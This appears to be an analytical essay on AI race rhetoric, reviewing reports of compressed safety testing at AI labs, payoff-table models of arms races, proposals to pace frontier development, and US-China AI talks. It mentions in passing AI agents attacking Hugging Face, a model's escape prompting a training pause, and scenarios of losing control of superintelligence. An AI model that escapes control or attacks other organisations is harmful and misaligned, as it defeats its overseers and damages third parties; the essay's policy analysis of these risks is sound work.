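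Several people had left AI laboratories with similar warnings before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies a new development in his case: important members of Anthropic's current staff publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their support makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disappointed employee, since they had jobs to lose. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, take from his account the idea that a company may see the danger and still refuse to slow down because it thinks a competitor will not do so.

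David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety systems team, said in an October 2026 interview that the company kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it went on training and releasing them. He called the pace inside the company "frenetic". Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response to an earlier essay of his. A spokesperson said that the company kept strengthening its safety practices, and paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI did pause and also released its first Critical model within weeks.

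Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about two years later. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he thinks that Anthropic hires people who care about others and that Amodei is sincere. But if they believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He was disturbed by how reluctant the company seemed to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind.

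Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to think it desirable to push forward. In race models, a team's good opinion of itself can raise its enmity, because a rival's victory looks worse compared with its own, even if no one exaggerates the rival's faults. However, Zarkesh is only one former employee, and his evidence is about how people reasoned rather than about a particular test they skipped.

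### Reports of shorter tests and late documents

Reports of shortened testing come closest to showing a direct loss of safety, but they rely mostly on anonymous sources. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

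In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. Its sources blamed pressure to release quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company revised its Preparedness Framework shortly after these reports, and the new version relied on automated tests supplemented by deeper reviews.

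The reports could be right that testing time fell, even if the shorter tests did no harm. A program can run thousands of test questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may cover work that took a month in 2023. But faster computers don't shorten some tests, such as those measuring how much a model helps biologists in a laboratory. A useful comparison would list which tests OpenAI ran on each model and which it stopped running.

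Companies have also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. A late document does not prove that the tests were late, and neither company gave competition as the reason.

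iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in late July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which studied the most serious dangers. OpenAI gave the work on biological and cyber risks to other teams and said that its Preparedness Framework still applied. The change may have put specialists closer to the people who build the models, or it may have left no single group responsible for the worst cases. The report does not link the decision to a rival.

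### Why the record cannot isolate race framing

| Date | Company | What changed | Reason given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | OpenAI | Less time to test new models | Sources blamed competition; OpenAI credited automation | Press, unnamed sources |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | Rivals' possible conduct | Written policy |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause | Competitors and weak regulation | Written policy |
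| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training and slowed Astra | Hacking incident and Astra's cyber abilities | Company statements |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Paused some higher-risk training | Security and alignment | Company statement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training for 11 days and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | A model's escape and safety standards | Company statements and press |
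| September 2026 (disclosed) | Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security | Zuckerberg's statement |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Security and alignment | Amodei's post |

In these cases, the companies cited rivals when they loosened a promise and cited safety problems when they tightened their practice. Competition could produce this pattern by making promises harder to keep. But a company that wants to drop a promise for some other reason, such as cost, would also prefer to blame its competitors.

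Companies have other reasons to hurry. They need revenue to pay for computing power, investors expect growth, and real rivals compete for their customers. By late October 2026, Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Competition can also favour caution, as Amodei's "race to the top" assumes. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes him on this and on his claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting practice but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for the danger. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages others to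 race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions.

Outsiders may also never hear about a company's restraint, such as an extra month of tests or a decision not to train a model. They know that Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022 only because the company later said so. Skipped tests are just as hard to detect unless an employee reports them, and employees may be afraid to. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, so outsiders may hear more criticism from its staff than from staff at a company without such a rule. The record for 2026 is unusually full partly because the models attacked other organisations, which made it hard for the companies to stay silent.

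To isolate the effect of race framing, researchers would need a case in which a company's beliefs about its rivals changed but its actual position did not. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is a possible test. Several American companies were preparing models at the time, and their executives drew different conclusions about how close China was. Researchers could use internal schedules to check whether the companies with the most alarmed executives cut the most testing, after adjusting for how many customers each company stood to lose. No company has published such schedules.

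## Whether a real rival justifies racing

Suppose the doubts about China's aims are mistaken, and its government is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. Whether the United States should race would still depend on how large the risks of moving too slowly are, how large the risks of building systems that do not do what people want are, and what China would do if the United States held back. Many speakers think a real rival is enough to justify racing. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, was right to compare the two risks when he ordered the armed forces to put AI into more of their systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

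### Two games that differ by one number

Game theorists set out such choices in payoff tables. In the two tables here, a country and its rival each decide whether to race or hold back. Each pair of numbers lists the country's payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers are illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays best, because the winner gets a prize that it can keep and use.

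| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Country races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it. They would need an outside penalty of more than 2 points for racing to make holding back the better choice.

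In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back too.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Country races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 12 to 2, because the winner might get a machine it cannot control or start a war during the race. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but if the rival holds back, it is now better to hold back too. Both sides racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

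Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this game a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence would be one. The assurance table uses their numbers. (Their own table fits their description only if the rival's payoff comes first in each pair. Read the other way, it makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does.)

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. A government that sees even a 15 percent chance that its rival will hold back should therefore hold back too.

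Rhetoric can change this answer. If a speaker persuades a government that the winner will dominate the world, the government may value racing alone at more than 10, and it will then act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. A claim that the rival is already racing lowers p. A speaker can also make coming second seem worse, as in Vice President JD Vance's worry, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, that if America paused, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

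Suppose such a warning lowers the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −20. To justify holding back, the government must then be about 72 percent sure that its rival will do the same, up from 11 percent. A government that thought the chances were even would switch from holding back to racing, although neither the rival nor the technology had changed. The warning might be true, but it is a claim about the consequences of a Chinese lead, and evidence that China is racing does not establish it.

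### Why a race to superintelligence might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who want to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. They don't try to prove either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to end badly, even for the leading country.

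Racing to build superintelligence could lead to war. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival that saw such a project nearing completion would face permanent subjection. It might attack the data centres and chip factories first, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, and gamble that a limited strike would not bring nuclear retaliation.

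Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger and doubt all of them. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but enormous data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because a rival that can steal the leader's work eliminates the lead, while one that cannot has more reason to attack.

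Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore go to war, each believing it was stronger. Leaders who feared that AI could destroy their country's nuclear forces might be quick to fire in a crisis, even if AI could not actually do so.

The next danger is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers, and the sudden jump in capability that gave it this power would leave them little time to learn to control it. A race increases the danger by drawing money and people away from safety research.

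The United States might win a race meant to protect democracy and still lose its own, even if the machine it built obeyed its owners. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the machine would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup far easier.

This argument works best against people like Leopold Aschenbrenner, who accepted both assumptions. It does not apply to someone who only wants American companies to stay ahead in the market. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson reach a similar view from the opposite premise, that leads are short. If they are, a country could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, wreck the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission. They think politicians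 who talk about winning should say openly whether they mean this.

The step about war is the least certain. Before attacking, a rival would have to recognise the danger in time, locate the right buildings and believe that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict, but those players did not risk losing real cities.

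### How much trust an agreement would need

Katzke and Futerman argue that two rational governments could agree not to build superintelligence, even if their means of checking on each other were far from perfect. They reason that mutual restraint is so much better than a race that each government needs only modest confidence that its rival will hold back. With the payoffs in the assurance table, 11 percent confidence is enough.

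But they also assume that governments consider nothing worse than being at a rival's mercy. If that outcome is worth −20, a government needs 72 percent confidence, and checking has to be much better. They would probably answer that a race is nearly as bad as a defeat. If each side gets −18 instead of 1 when both race, the confidence needed falls back to 20 percent. So the disagreement is largely about how much a country protects itself by joining a race that its rival has already begun.

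One of their examples shows how much the decision to race depends on judging the rival correctly. An American government is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, and considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, at a 10 percent risk to all humanity. If it had put the chance of China building superintelligence at 5 percent, it would have waited, by the same reasoning. Governments have made much larger errors than this about rivals' weapons.

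Katzke and Futerman draw on arms control research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why inspection is difficult. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure the other side is keeping its word, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Agreements are easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian goods and is not part of ordinary economic life. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres, which satellites can see.

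That seems less likely now that companies approach superintelligence by improving models that they also sell. Satellite images can show a data centre, but inspectors cannot use them to distinguish a forbidden training run from work on the next commercial product. Katzke and Futerman accept that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

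### The danger of holding back alone

People who defend racing often reply that if one side holds back, whoever is less careful takes the lead. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same argument about countries.

The reply is right that holding back alone is dangerous. In both tables, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, the worst result, so this danger does not show which table is accurate. In an assurance game, it is a reason to find out what the rival is doing and offer to hold back if the rival does too. It becomes a reason to race only if the rival refuses or nobody can check whether it is holding back.

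The reply also depends on the follower keeping its speed when the leader slows down. Arbel and Tokson argue that leaders often speed up their rivals. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Spying would strengthen this effect, because commercial data centres are easier to break into than nuclear laboratories. A Chinese company would slow down when American companies did if it relied on copying, but not if it had good ideas of its own.

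Some precautions do not require trusting a rival. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with other countries. Protecting models from theft, for example, makes them harder for criminals to misuse and stops a rival from catching up by stealing them, so even a government determined to win the race has a reason to pay for it.

### What researchers can do

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for less competitive ways to describe AI. They also thought AI researchers had a role in responding to both the race and the talk about it.

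In an assurance game, a false belief about the rival can start a race that neither side wants. Researchers might help correct such beliefs, because they may know the rival's laboratories better than politicians do. John McCarthy, for example, had visited ICOT and could tell American readers in 1983 how few people worked there. When researchers from rival countries work together on preventing accidents, they also give each side some evidence that the other cares about preventing them.

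Researchers can be wrong about rivals too, as Arthur Compton was about the German bomb. Describing the rivalry in friendlier terms would not help in a real prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still gain by racing. The American scientists who know Chinese laboratories best are often those with Chinese colleagues, and that group lost funding after 2018.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

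In their July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Two months later the head of Anthropic took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could catch up. He blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

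Amodei proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

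He also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express reports that he supported keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and wanted stronger measures against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. His argument resembles Aschenbrenner's case for spending part of a lead on safety.

A lead allows only a limited delay before the rival catches up. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and China's speed does not depend on theirs. They can stop for eight months, or work at half speed for sixteen. Either way, they gain eight months for safety before China catches up. Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are an old and rough measure of the American lead, but a two-year delay would clearly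 require a much longer lead or a Chinese slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes Amodei's admission that the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

The two halves of Amodei's plan may conflict. Chip controls can lengthen the American lead and so give more time, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to think that the slowdown is meant to keep them behind, and his last step depends on those leaders. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter as well.

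Amodei's position in the industry also drew criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race invites the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on progress could help the leading company stay ahead, though it would also stop that company from extending its lead.

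In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them. He argued that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejected the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If so, slowing down can make AI safer, but it also matters who builds it. Amodei's case for caution therefore rests partly on the belief that led him to found a competitor to OpenAI.

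### The answers from Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". In terms of the payoff tables, he was claiming that being the only one to race has a very high payoff. The slogan leaves out what the winner would get and how long it would last, and the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ on those points.

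Chinese state media rejected the proposal for a different reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from the global governance of AI. The accusation of exclusion is hard to reconcile with his last step, which was to seek an understanding with governments like China's. But he did support technological barriers, so the rest of the charge had some basis. The newspaper's attack is weaker evidence of China's intentions than what its government agreed to later that month.

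### The talks between the United States and China

Chinese and US officials talked about AI before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington in late September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement that a first dialogue took place during trade negotiations in the United States.

At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about incidents. China's State Council announced nearly the same thing but called it an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the White House's name for the dialogue does not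 mean that the two countries had agreed to negotiate over machines smarter than people. Neither text limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expected the channel to be used for a warning if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to be reported. Such a channel can help even governments that distrust each other. If an American AI system accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was an accident before Beijing retaliated. Washington would have less reason to report an embarrassing failure that nobody in China had noticed.

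Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreement might already be close to the limit of what relations between America and China allowed. He thought America was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder. He still saw value in talks that helped both governments understand the risks.

In November the United States and China took steps towards both cooperation and rivalry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Three days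 later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader statement from Xi, that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control".

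Such a promise is very hard to check. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds takes part in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on its recommendations. Without inspections, each side will probably keep the promise only if it thinks automatic warfare would be bad for its own forces.

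The mix of cooperation and rivalry continued into December. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, while its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over chips. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year. Press reports do not make clear whether the formal AI session planned for November took place.

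These events do not fit either payoff table neatly, because each table gives a country only one choice, covering everything. Governments can cooperate on accidents and military use while competing over chips and models. A real rivalry did not prevent an agreement, though some race talk implies it would. But both governments agreed only to measures that slowed them little, so it is unclear whether either would accept a limit on its most advanced systems.

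### Fear and deadlines in the case for slowing down

People who want to slow AI down also say that disaster is close and that people must act now. Their claims deserve the same questions as claims about a rival, including what evidence supports them, what would prove them wrong, who gains from them, and whether they justify the action demanded.

Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, powerful AI agents no longer acting as their developers intended could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is better than most because he specified a kind of harm, an amount and a period that ends in September 2027. But he said only that this could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't.

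His evidence is stronger than the rumour of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", since OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face. Inferring damage on the scale he described from that attack is still a large leap, similar to the one American analysts made about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Companies also learn from attacks, and several tightened their security after this one.

Alexandr Wang has warned about both losing the AI race and losing control of AI. In January 2025 he told Trump in an advertisement that America must win the AI war. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more intelligent than they are. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027".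 The new year was only weeks away, and a new Congress would start then, but there was no known threshold in the technology at that date.

Calls to slow down also need justification. An extra year makes AI safer only if developers use it for safety work, and if developers who have not slowed down do not reach the dangerous systems first. Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die because those cures came a year later, and advocates of slowing down have to account for those deaths.
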